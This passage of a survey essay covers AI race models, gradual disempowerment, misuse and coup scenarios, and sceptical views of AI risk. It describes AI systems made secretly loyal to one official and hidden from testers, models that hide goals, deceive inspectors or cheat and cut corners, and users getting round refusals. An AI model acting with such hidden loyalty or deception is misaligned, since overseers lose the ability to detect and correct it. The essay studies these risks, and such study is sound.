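A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether a small cut in precautions would win it the race, but it knows the cut would make its AI more dangerous if it was going to win anyway. A team that can see a rival close behind has a much stronger reason to cut. With two teams, if neither knows where it stands, both take complete precautions, so more information can only lead them to take fewer precautions.

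However, when enmity is low and skill counts for little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a large field is rarely weak. When capability ranges from 0 to 6 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

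The finding about information probably does not carry over to real companies, because each team in the model chooses its precautions only once, while companies make these decisions continually. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible when the more advanced firm's capabilities exceed a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed rate as safety research progresses. The firms can practise *pacing*, which means slowing capability gains without stopping them permanently, so that safety work keeps up. Each firm may hold back because it expects that speeding up would lead its rival to do the same. Secrecy weakens that threat, since a firm that hides its progress can build a lead before its rival responds. Openness about capabilities is therefore more likely to help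 than the older model suggests.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms don't always race. When the risk of disaster is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels, both racing and pacing are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one example, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. Both firms would prefer to pace together, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down. When the risk is high enough, constant racing is no longer stable, but pacing still is.

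This is encouraging, but both firms in the model know how large the risk is, whereas real developers disagree greatly about it. A company that thinks the danger is small will race, and its more worried rivals then have to decide whether to follow.

A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the Armstrong model, objected that teams in the model fix their precautions in advance, whereas a company might greatly increase its safety effort once its leaders believed that their own work threatened everyone. The model also assumes the same enmity between every pair of teams and leaves out regulators and binding agreements.

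This view's most important assumption is that any team can have complete safety if it accepts being slow, which MIRI denies. If MIRI is right, even a leader with no rivals would lose control, and competition mostly affects how soon. If safety work barely slowed development, companies would have little reason to skip it. Competition is therefore the main problem only if safety is achievable but slows development substantially.

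### Whether anybody can win

Katja Grace argued in a May 2023 Time article, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, that the comparison with weapons is misleading. In a classic arms race, two countries can spend heavily without either gaining an advantage, but one could in theory get ahead and win. With AI, the winner may be the AI itself, so a developer can lose by rushing. She compared developers to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that somebody else might sprint, and that he would at least sprint more carefully than they would.

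The prospect of a shared disaster doesn't remove the temptation, though. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams know that a disaster is worth nothing to any of them, yet at enmity 1 they accept an 80% chance of one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues, against a common intuition, that even a very large catastrophe might not deter everyone, because the losers would suffer from it as much as the winner. A developer that holds back therefore gives up the prize without escaping the danger.

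Grace says the right choice depends on several things, including how much safety a slower pace buys, how bad it is to come second, and how much the danger grows when one more party speeds up. Someone crossing thin ice should walk if their own sprint is what would break it. If another person's sprint will break it anyway, walking won't save them, and they would do better to get that person to stop. Grace thinks people have barely explored ways of doing this. She also notes that most people have little stake in whether Meta beats Microsoft, while the companies' researchers and investors may have a large one.

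Countries might have more at stake than companies. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) examine the view that it is in a country's own interest to build AGI before its rivals do. Supporters of this view expect the winner to gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough superiority to dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the view as a game between two countries and change the payoffs as their argument proceeds. The table shows what one country gets in each case, and only the order of the numbers matters.

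| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubting the winner's advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if neither raced.

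Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this understates the risks. Besides a takeover by misaligned AI, they list catastrophic misuse, preventive war, a cascading breakdown of social systems, and a gradual transfer of power to AI. Alignment by itself would remove only the danger of misaligned takeover. Addressing the others requires laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build. A race would also make technical safety work less useful. Testing that reveals a dangerous system achieves little if competition keeps the developer from stopping. And if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems.

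They also doubt that the winner would gain so much. Dominating a rival might take a very large lead, which the rival could shrink by stealing the model or by sabotaging or bombing the data centres. AI systems that rapidly improved one another might create a large enough lead, but would also make it more likely that no country controlled the result.

The final row is what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which holding back is best for each country as long as the other does the same. The extra risks are not enough to produce this change, since in the second row each country still does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The change requires that racing while the other holds back be no better than mutual restraint, so the argument depends heavily on the doubts about a decisive advantage and the hopes for cooperation.

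Racing is also still the better response to a rival that races, since it is worth 1 and holding back is worth 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because holding back makes a rival less likely to race. They also mention that human extinction might be far worse than domination by a rival. If so, a race between the two countries could be worth less than 0, and a country should then hold back even if its rival is determined to race.

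*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) sets out a model that can be used to calculate how much a country must care about winning before it makes sense to race. A country that races and wins has an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. In a simplified case, two equal countries have paused and each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 1 − *W*/2. A country that was certain to win by racing would expect 0.85, so even that country would benefit from racing only if *W* were above 0.3.

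Rendall and colleagues warn that if the United States races China, it could lose or provoke a war, or people could lose control of the AI. They doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence, so an American sprint might start a race that the United States would then lose, even though the usual reason for racing is fear of being overtaken.

War could start in several ways. Armies would automate more decisions and have less time to think in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments might both believe they would win. A government that expected to fall permanently behind might attack while it still could. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that such an attack would happen soon. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear-armed country over its data centres would be extraordinarily risky. But they think a government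 might take that risk if its rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

Besides leaving less time for alignment research, a race encourages secrecy and makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on safety. It also gives the least cautious developer great influence over the outcome. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. They also quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. Officials who thought this way would have high enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' sense.

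### Losing control without a takeover

Competition could also lead people to lose control without any accident or attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes passive loss of control across a whole society. The paper first considers why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People influence both by voting and choosing what to buy, but they also matter because neither can work without them. About 60% of American national income goes to labour, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and even a dictator needs soldiers and officials.

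AI that did people's work more cheaply would make firms and governments much less dependent on them. A firm that kept a person in charge of every important decision would be slower than its competitors and might go out of business. Governments would face similar pressure from foreign rivals. Even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked, people would still lose influence over the economy and government. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning individual systems is not enough to prevent loss of control.

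Their best historical comparison is with states that live on oil revenue. These governments depend less on taxing their citizens, so they can give them less attention. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same. Ordinary remedies could make this worse. If the government supported everyone who had lost their wages, citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state stopped depending on them for its own.

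In the milder outcome, people become richer but have less and less say in what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction.

One objection is that voters would notice and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence both politics and public opinion. That would make resistance harder, but it might still succeed. A gradual process leaves time to respond, and some of its signs would be easy to see, such as a steep fall in labour's share of American income, which has been remarkably stable for over a century.

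*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this type and notes that they all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because AI development needs chip factories, power stations and investors, and a society whose institutions were failing might not be able to sustain them. This objection is stronger against a general collapse than against the milder outcome, in which the economy does well but people matter less to it.

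A firm or government without rivals could keep people in charge and would only have to pay more to do so. Some of the pressure to rely on AI instead would remain, since people also turn to AI because it is cheap, patient and pleasant to talk to.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, agrees that a close race would be extremely dangerous but concludes that the United States should try to get well ahead. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he argues that superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive military advantage, and that an authoritarian government could use it to conquer other countries and control its own people completely. If democracies and their rivals are nearly level, he argues, each side will abandon caution for fear that the other will finish first. Rendall and colleagues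 quote him as saying that democracies with a healthy lead can "cash in" some of it on extra alignment work.

Armstrong and colleagues' formula supports him up to a point, since under it a careful leader with a distant rival is safer than two careful developers side by side. The leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, so at enmity 1, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.6 cuts the chance of disaster from 80% to 40%.

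But going faster doesn't necessarily increase the lead, because the rival may speed up too. Going faster may also increase enmity. Suppose a country begins with a lead of 0.2 and enmity at 0.4, which gives a safety level of 0.5. It then speeds up, raising its lead to 0.3 but frightening its rival so much that enmity doubles to 0.8. Its safety level falls to 0.375 despite the larger lead. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Aschenbrenner's essay on these grounds, arguing that by presenting AI as a contest for national security, he makes the dangerous world he describes more likely.

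A country could also widen its lead by slowing its rival down. Anthropic says that democracies must lead in AI and argues that their task is largely to avoid making it easier for China's Communist Party to catch up. Aschenbrenner likewise wants much better security at American laboratories. Protecting models from theft is the most convincing part of the case for slowing a rival, since it preserves a lead without requiring anyone to skip a safety test and also keeps dangerous models away from criminals. Limits on what a rival can buy have a similar advantage, but they could increase hostility.

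A lead helps only if the leader uses the extra time to work on safety. Teams in the model do this because their only goal is a successful AI. A real government might instead use the time to extend its power. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has announced that it seeks global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about alignment. They add that an American monopoly on AI could empower a dictator at home, and that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China will not go to war to prevent such a monopoly.

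Supporters of racing often argue that safety rules would make the United States lose its lead. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that their effect on the lead is so small that nobody can be sure whether they help or hurt. If that is right, a democracy can take precautions and keep its lead, which would weaken the claim that competition between countries forces them to be reckless. Two companies a month apart are in a different position, because even a short delay could put the leader behind.

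Aschenbrenner's case is strongest for someone who knows that an authoritarian rival will race whatever happens and thinks the rival's victory would be about as bad as losing control of AI. In the model, that person's enmity is close to 1. They fear that China would win with an AI that works perfectly but obeys the wrong people.

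## The view that deliberate misuse is the more pressing danger

People who consider misuse the more pressing danger generally expect developers to make AI systems obedient, or at least obedient enough to be useful, but they worry about who will command those systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system can be misused while doing what its user wants, because the user supplies the harmful goal and the system adds to what that user can do.

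### Why misuse could come first

To take control of the world, an AI system would have to outwit governments, armies and its own developers, and keep doing so. A criminal needs a much less capable system. The ransom gang in the blackout, for example, needed only an agent that could break into computers.

*Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, a forum post, argues that progress towards AGI is gradual and that each advance starts with one research group and soon reaches everybody. It concludes that a very capable but not quite superhuman system will arrive before AGI, and predicts that people will use such power "stupidly, selfishly or both".

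Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, considers existing models already capable enough to be useful to attackers. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, compares eight weapons technologies that AI might improve. He regards bioweapons and cyberattacks as the near-term dangers, because AI can help with them mainly through software and both are becoming more accessible. Nanoweapons and weapons in orbit come much later on his list.

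By contrast, Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* predicts that the danger from misalignment will rise rapidly around the time AI can replace much of people's intellectual work. If both predictions are right, there will be a period when AI can help a terrorist but could not take over by itself.

That period might be short. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Franzen (2026) reports that Amodei warned in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Even a lead of a few months could matter, since Hendrycks and colleagues expect severe malicious use to destabilise society and make other AI risks more likely.

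### Motives that already exist

Some people want to hurt others and tend to adopt whatever tools are available, so the case for fearing misuse doesn't depend on predicting what goals an AI will acquire in training. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compares AI to electricity and computer networks, which criminals, terrorists and authoritarian governments use because at some point a general-purpose technology is easier to use than to avoid.

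*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions about AI risk, found eight speakers who argued that AI systems are tools with no will of their own, so any danger to civilisation must come from the people using them. The study counts this as an optimistic argument because the speakers used it to dismiss the fear of autonomous AI. Seven speakers on the pessimistic side feared that a few organisations or states would use AI to control whole populations, a fear someone can hold while also expecting AI to escape control.

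Franzen thinks people are much more likely to send AI on destructive missions than AI is to exterminate people by itself. He argues that any system powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value its existence, and that people could fight back with other powerful systems. But the first argument is a theory of machine motives, and it is no better supported than the hope that a superintelligence would act morally. The existence of some dangerous people is enough to show that misuse is dangerous, but showing that it is more dangerous than loss of control also requires a reason to think that control will mostly hold.

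### How small chances add up

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have made an atomic bomb from a piece of metal, some glass and a battery. A real one needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In his scenario, physicists could not have kept the secret for long, and extortionists, nihilists and people who were merely curious would have destroyed many cities.

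Bostrom hypothesises that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in unprecedented ways. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. At present, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing illegal things, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary enormously. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

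The more damage a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. This is one reason people who fear misuse talk so much about biology.

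Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual", and finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it. Boaz Barak's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) mentions that nearly a billion people use ChatGPT. If one in a million of them belonged to the residual, a billion users would include 1,000 such people. Let *q* be the chance that any one of them carries out a mass-casualty attack with AI's help in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds that year is

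1 − (1 − *q*)^1000

The values of *q* in the table are illustrations, not estimates, and the attempts are assumed to be independent.

| Yearly chance per person (*q*) | At least one attack in a year | At least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 9.5% |

When *q* is 1 in 10,000, each of these people will almost certainly fail, but an attack within ten years is still more likely than not. The table also shows that cutting *q* tenfold with safeguards hardly changes the ten-year probability if *q* starts at 1 in 100, but lowers it from 63% to 9.5% if *q* starts at 1 in 10,000.

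Reducing the number of willing attackers helps even less. Bostrom estimates that halving their number might lower this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. The number needed to devastate civilisation with some future weapon is uncertain by several orders of magnitude, so halving the number of willing attackers would rarely bring it below that threshold.

The calculation depends on *q*, and there are reasons to think *q* is small. Bostrom's figure of one in a million describes people who would destroy a city if it were easy, but making a pathogen takes months of careful work. Barak, a computer scientist with posts at Harvard and OpenAI, notes that attackers also have to get materials, manufacture the weapon and distribute it undetected. He adds that cyberattacks are common, while biological, chemical and nuclear attacks are very rare. He is less sure about biology because many people may be able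 to get the materials and equipment, which leaves knowledge as the main obstacle. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which consulted 272 experts, quotes one who fears that AI could help novices make existing weapons and specialists make new ones.

Amodei thinks the best objection, though he has rarely heard it, is that people who could use AI to release a plague may not want to. A plague might infect whoever released it and is hard to aim at particular victims. It also doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people, most of whom may lack the patience for months of work. He thinks these reasons are too weak to rely on, because ideological terrorists can be very patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were, and one person with the motive is enough. He thinks an attack is unlikely as soon as the means become widely available, but sees a serious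 risk of one over a few years and millions of users.

Harm doesn't always require malice. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a case in which most research teams think a biological AI model is too dangerous to publish, but one optimistic team publishes it in the hope of saving lives and so decides the outcome for everyone.

### People who want power

Amodei distinguishes *misuse for destruction*, in which individuals or small groups, such as terrorists, use AI to kill on a large scale, from *misuse for seizing power*, in which larger and more established actors use it to dominate others. He thinks we should worry "likely substantially more" about the seizure of power.

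His main reason is that obedient AI systems would free a dictator from relying on people who might refuse an order. A government could use them to fly enormous swarms of armed drones, to list everyone who disagrees with it, to shape each citizen's opinions through an AI companion that has known them for years, and to plan its strategy. Amodei ranks the actors he fears in order of severity:

1. The Chinese Communist Party
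2. Democracies that are competitive in AI
3. Other undemocratic countries with large data centres
4. AI companies, which he admits is awkward for the head of one to say

Amodei is not confident that nuclear weapons would deter conquest, because AI might find submarines or disable the satellites that detect a launch. A takeover through surveillance and propaganda might also never offer a clear moment to threaten retaliation. Martin, however, rates a worldwide totalitarian state as having low plausibility, since totalitarian states are rare, and considers war between great powers the biggest threat. Martin calls his ratings first impressions, and Amodei gives no numbers, so their disagreement rests on judgement.

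Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) describe in more detail how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. In their story, set in 2030, the American government puts its most advanced AI work under one director, Nathan Reeves. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. His AI adviser, which nobody else can use, suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him. Each generation builds this loyalty into the next, and outside testers can't find it because the project is so far ahead of them. The army then buys drones and tanks that run on these systems. When the President is about to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders robots to surround the White House.

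At each stage, Reeves gets rid of people who could have refused an order or warned somebody. He wouldn't need to command the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when other forces didn't intervene. Davidson and his co-authors consider such coups comparable in importance to an AI takeover and much more neglected. Some of the technology already exists: researchers have built demonstration models that hide a goal until they can act on it. But the scenario also requires one project to gain a very large lead, and an army to rely on that project's systems without adequate safeguards.

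Barak worries about a less dramatic route, in which a government could send AI tax inspectors after its political opponents. The AI inspectors would not leak, blow the whistle or resign, as human inspectors might. Most laws that restrain governments were written before such systems existed, and he expects courts and legislatures to adopt AI more slowly than the executive branches they are supposed to check.

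This kind of misuse needs a different argument from the one about terrorists. Davidson and his co-authors are concerned with AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy, so a coup might not come long before loss of control. The number of users an AI has doesn't matter either, because only a few people could attempt a coup. But those people wouldn't need unusual motives, since many leaders have wanted more power than the law gave them.

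### When the malicious actor is an insider

Many safeguards against misuse are designed to stop outsiders. A company trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, vets its customers and protects the model's weights from theft. These measures help against a gang, but they don't stop the company's chief executive, who can order a version that never refuses, or a government that controls the company. Shutting outsiders out can even help these insiders, because it leaves powerful systems in fewer hands. Barak describes this as a tension between controlling AI and distributing it, and thinks neither extreme is likely to work.

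The same problem affects Bostrom's remedy for the apocalyptic residual, which is policing so effective that it stops attackers before they act. In its most intense form, everybody would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, AI would analyze the recordings, and officers would step in when something looked suspicious. At $140 a person per year, monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1% of world output. Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could have very serious downsides but says almost nothing about them. Martin describes one, where a government introduces surveillance for a good reason and never gives it up. A ruler who inherited Bostrom's system would already have much of the power that Amodei fears.

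AI systems could refuse to help people seize power. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces parts of the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its models, which counts an illegitimate seizure of power by people, "including Anthropic employees or Anthropic itself", among the worst catastrophes. Barak shares the intention but thinks that relying on a model's character is bound to fail. He argues that a model in a classified facility can't read the news or talk to a neighbour, so it may not realise that it is taking part in a coup, and that armed forces will want systems that follow predictable rules. He also doesn't want an AI deciding for itself to leak state secrets, even though he thinks Edward Snowden's leaks were good for civil liberties.

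Barak would rather use AI to monitor the people in power. An AI monitor can read a huge number of documents, and its operators can erase its memory afterwards, so a government could safely show it more secrets than it would show a human inspector. The proposal is sensible, but it works only if those in power give the monitors access, and someone planning a coup would try to keep them out.

### How alignment can help the wrong person

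Safety research can make some misuse risks worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that developers of an AI capable enough to dominate humanity face a dilemma, because success and failure at alignment both threaten catastrophe. A misaligned AI may take over for its own purposes, while an aligned one does what the people in charge of it want, and they could use it to rule everyone else.

They then argue that alignment doesn't have to lead to misuse. A system is always aligned with somebody, such as a user, a company or a whole population, and the danger falls on whoever is left out. A system that served the interests of every being that matters morally would leave nobody out. They therefore focus on whether the methods developers use in practice make misuse easier.

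Researchers who consider misuse the more pressing danger think many methods for making models behave well could also be used to make them harmful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first is trained to give answers that the second rates highly. This works whether the people comparing the answers are kind or cruel. In representation engineering, researchers identify the internal activity that goes with a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it to make the model more or less honest. *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* acknowledges that its method, in which a model gives the feedback instead of people, could make harmful systems easier to train.

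Ordinary users benefit from this training even if they can't repeat it. A poisoner, for example, gets more help from a model that gives accurate, useful answers than from one that rambles. Developers also train models to withhold dangerous answers, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that users keep finding ways around this and that a little further training can undo it. Developers are in a much stronger position than users because they can retrain the system to pursue whatever they like, as can a government that coerces them or a thief who steals the weights.

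Some properties that make a system safer also make it easier to misuse. Safety researchers often want AI to be *corrigible*, meaning that people can correct its goals, but this could also let a usurper change them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish *static* alignment, in which a system's goals match someone's at one moment, from *dynamic* alignment, in which they continue to match as that person's goals change. Dynamic alignment is better protection against a system that drifts away from its owner, but a dictator would also want it, since plans change over the years.

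Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, show that governments already use alignment methods for their own ends. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that it must refuse. About half of these prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The companies use much the same techniques as a developer who wants a model to refuse to help with bombs.

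This evidence supports only part of the argument, because censorship is far less harmful than a coup or a plague. It shows that alignment methods serve whoever controls the training, but not how much *safety* research adds to the danger, since companies would want obedient products anyway. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter "necessarily speculative". Neither they nor Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to stop.

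They would put more effort into methods that protect against one danger without adding to the other. Their best candidate is *robustness*, which keeps a system's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile input. Robustness research tries to make a system stick to its goals, whatever they are, so it gives a would-be dictator no direct way to choose them. But a very robust system with bad goals would be hard to correct. They also recommend *AI control*, which means methods for limiting the damage a system can do even if it is misaligned. These could include monitoring, especially if it took account of who was using the system and for what. In principle, developers could also build systems that plan less or have strictly limited goals, so that even a misaligned one would have less reason to seize power.

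Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also want developers to test for misuse by their own staff or by someone who steals the system, not only by customers. They think alignment papers should state whether a new technique could help malicious people. They are most confident in social measures, such as easing competition between developers, because these rarely reduce one danger while increasing the other.

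### Whether misuse requires control first

Anyone who shares MIRI's view can reply that misuse on the largest scale is a problem only for people who have already solved the harder problem of controlling AI.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that alignment comes in degrees, and that a slightly aligned system may be worse than an unaligned one. It could be obedient enough to carry out one catastrophic order without being safe enough to rule out a takeover. Today's models are already both useful and unreliable. Barak observes that they cheat, cut corners and misread instructions, but that their failures are usually related to the task. They don't generally pretend to do one job while secretly pursuing another. A terrorist could use such a model the way programmers do, by checking its work and asking again.

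Partial control is much less useful to someone who wants to rule than to a terrorist. A terrorist needs an AI to cooperate only until the weapon is finished, whereas Reeves needs his systems to obey him for the rest of his life, even after they become far more intelligent than he is. He has also dismissed the people who could have checked the systems for him, and he can't easily replace those people because most others would oppose what he is doing. If the systems had goals of their own, his coup would put them in charge of the army. MIRI's reply is therefore fairly strong against the fear of a lasting AI dictatorship but weak against the fear of a single devastating attack.

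## Sceptics of both dangers, and how researchers' opinions divide

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt the expectation, shared by people who fear misuse and people who fear loss of control, that AI will fairly soon give enormous power to people or to AI itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to change society profoundly, but over decades, and with people in control throughout.

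### Why slow adoption would leave people in control

AI companies can improve a model in months, but Narayanan and Kapoor think its effects depend on two slower processes. Somebody has to turn the model into useful products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Electricity, for example, barely showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

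Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. A sepsis-prediction tool from the medical software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which gave away the answer in testing but was no use for an early warning. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety problems like this, and the regulation that deals with them, to keep adoption slow wherever the stakes are high.

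Narayanan and Kapoor think loss of control depends less on a system's abilities than on its power, meaning what it can change in the world. MIRI expects a sufficiently capable system to gain power whatever people do, so it thinks the outcome depends entirely on the system's goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep the system from gaining power, through ordinary safety engineering such as audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and *least privilege*, the rule that a program gets access only to what its task requires. Under that rule, the agent in the blackout would have had no connection from the company's network to the grid. They don't want to rely on alignment, or on a person who approves every action, since that person may soon start approving actions without checking them.

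Narayanan and Kapoor also question whether "superintelligence" is a coherent idea. People use tools, including AI, so they think the fair comparison is between an AI system and people who have AI to help them. In chess, a human partner adds almost nothing to the AI, but they think few important tasks are like chess. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

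Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative risk*, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They doubt that a misaligned system would be trusted with large jobs, because organisations try AI out on small ones first. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

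MIRI could reply that a system planning to seize power would hide its plan by behaving well, and so would pay for the paperclips. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem. Developers can inspect a system's internal workings, use other AI systems to look for deceit, and fall back on safeguards outside the system. The history of technology offers little evidence about whether this would work on a system more capable than its inspectors, because earlier technologies, such as steam engines, did not try to deceive the people inspecting them.

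Passive loss of control is a difficult case for these sceptics. They expect markets to keep people in charge because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. But in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, firms hand over decisions because the systems work well, so there would be few costly mistakes to slow them down.

### Old remedies for races and misuse

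Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies cut corners on safety to beat competitors. Steamboat operators, meatpackers and mine owners did so while other people suffered the harm. Regulation then made the companies pay for the harm they caused, and the races ended.

Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar pattern in self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, has the best safety record and leads the market. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. They therefore recommend separate rules for each industry in which a race develops.

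This is compatible with Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, in which competition had made Uber careless. However, the penalty came only after a pedestrian had died. An industry can learn this way from accidents it survives, but there might be no regulator left to act if a developer lost control of a superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media went differently, because it is hard to prove which product caused which harm. They also leave out military AI, which excludes several of the worst races that other researchers fear. For civilian AI, they see no obvious reason for governments to race, since accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them. They point out that nuclear power, unlike nuclear weapons, never set off an arms race. The comparison with nuclear power fits a faulty medical system better than an agent that can copy itself onto computers abroad.

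On misuse, they argue that a model often can't tell what it is helping with. Suppose an attacker wants an employee's password. The attacker asks a model to summarise the employee's public posts and, in a separate request, to write a persuasive email. A marketing department might make the same requests, and only the attacker's own software shows how they fit together. A model that refused these requests would be useless to the marketers.

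Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences must be downstream of the model, where an attack reaches its target. Email filters can catch phishing messages, and browsers can block fake login pages. Suppliers can screen orders and governments can track dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks.

### Resilience or restricted access

This approach relies on *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. The alternative is *nonproliferation*, or limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Possible measures include licences, export controls on chips and a ban on *open weights*, which are model parameters published for anyone to download, run and modify.

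Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation would be very hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also consider it brittle, because if a society relies on keeping a model away from criminals, a single leak can remove its main defence. They add that restrictions would leave fewer organisations in control of AI. When many products run on the same model, one flaw exposes them all, as happened when worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s.

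In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of slow economic change but argued that AI was dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action. They replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Slow adoption therefore doesn't protect against misuse, and their case depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new ability, and on how well society prepares.

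Kapoor and Narayanan have a good precedent in software security. Automated tools that anyone could download have found flaws in programs on a superhuman scale for years. These tools became central to defence, partly because defenders have deeper access than attackers to the systems they test. Still, in the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk too. But they estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If nonproliferation can gain only those months, they argue, governments should put most of their effort into defences.

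Someone can favour resilience without being a sceptic. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner broadly accepts the worry that widely available AI could lead to thousands or even millions of deaths, but she thinks a serious nonproliferation regime would be ineffective and would damage freedom.

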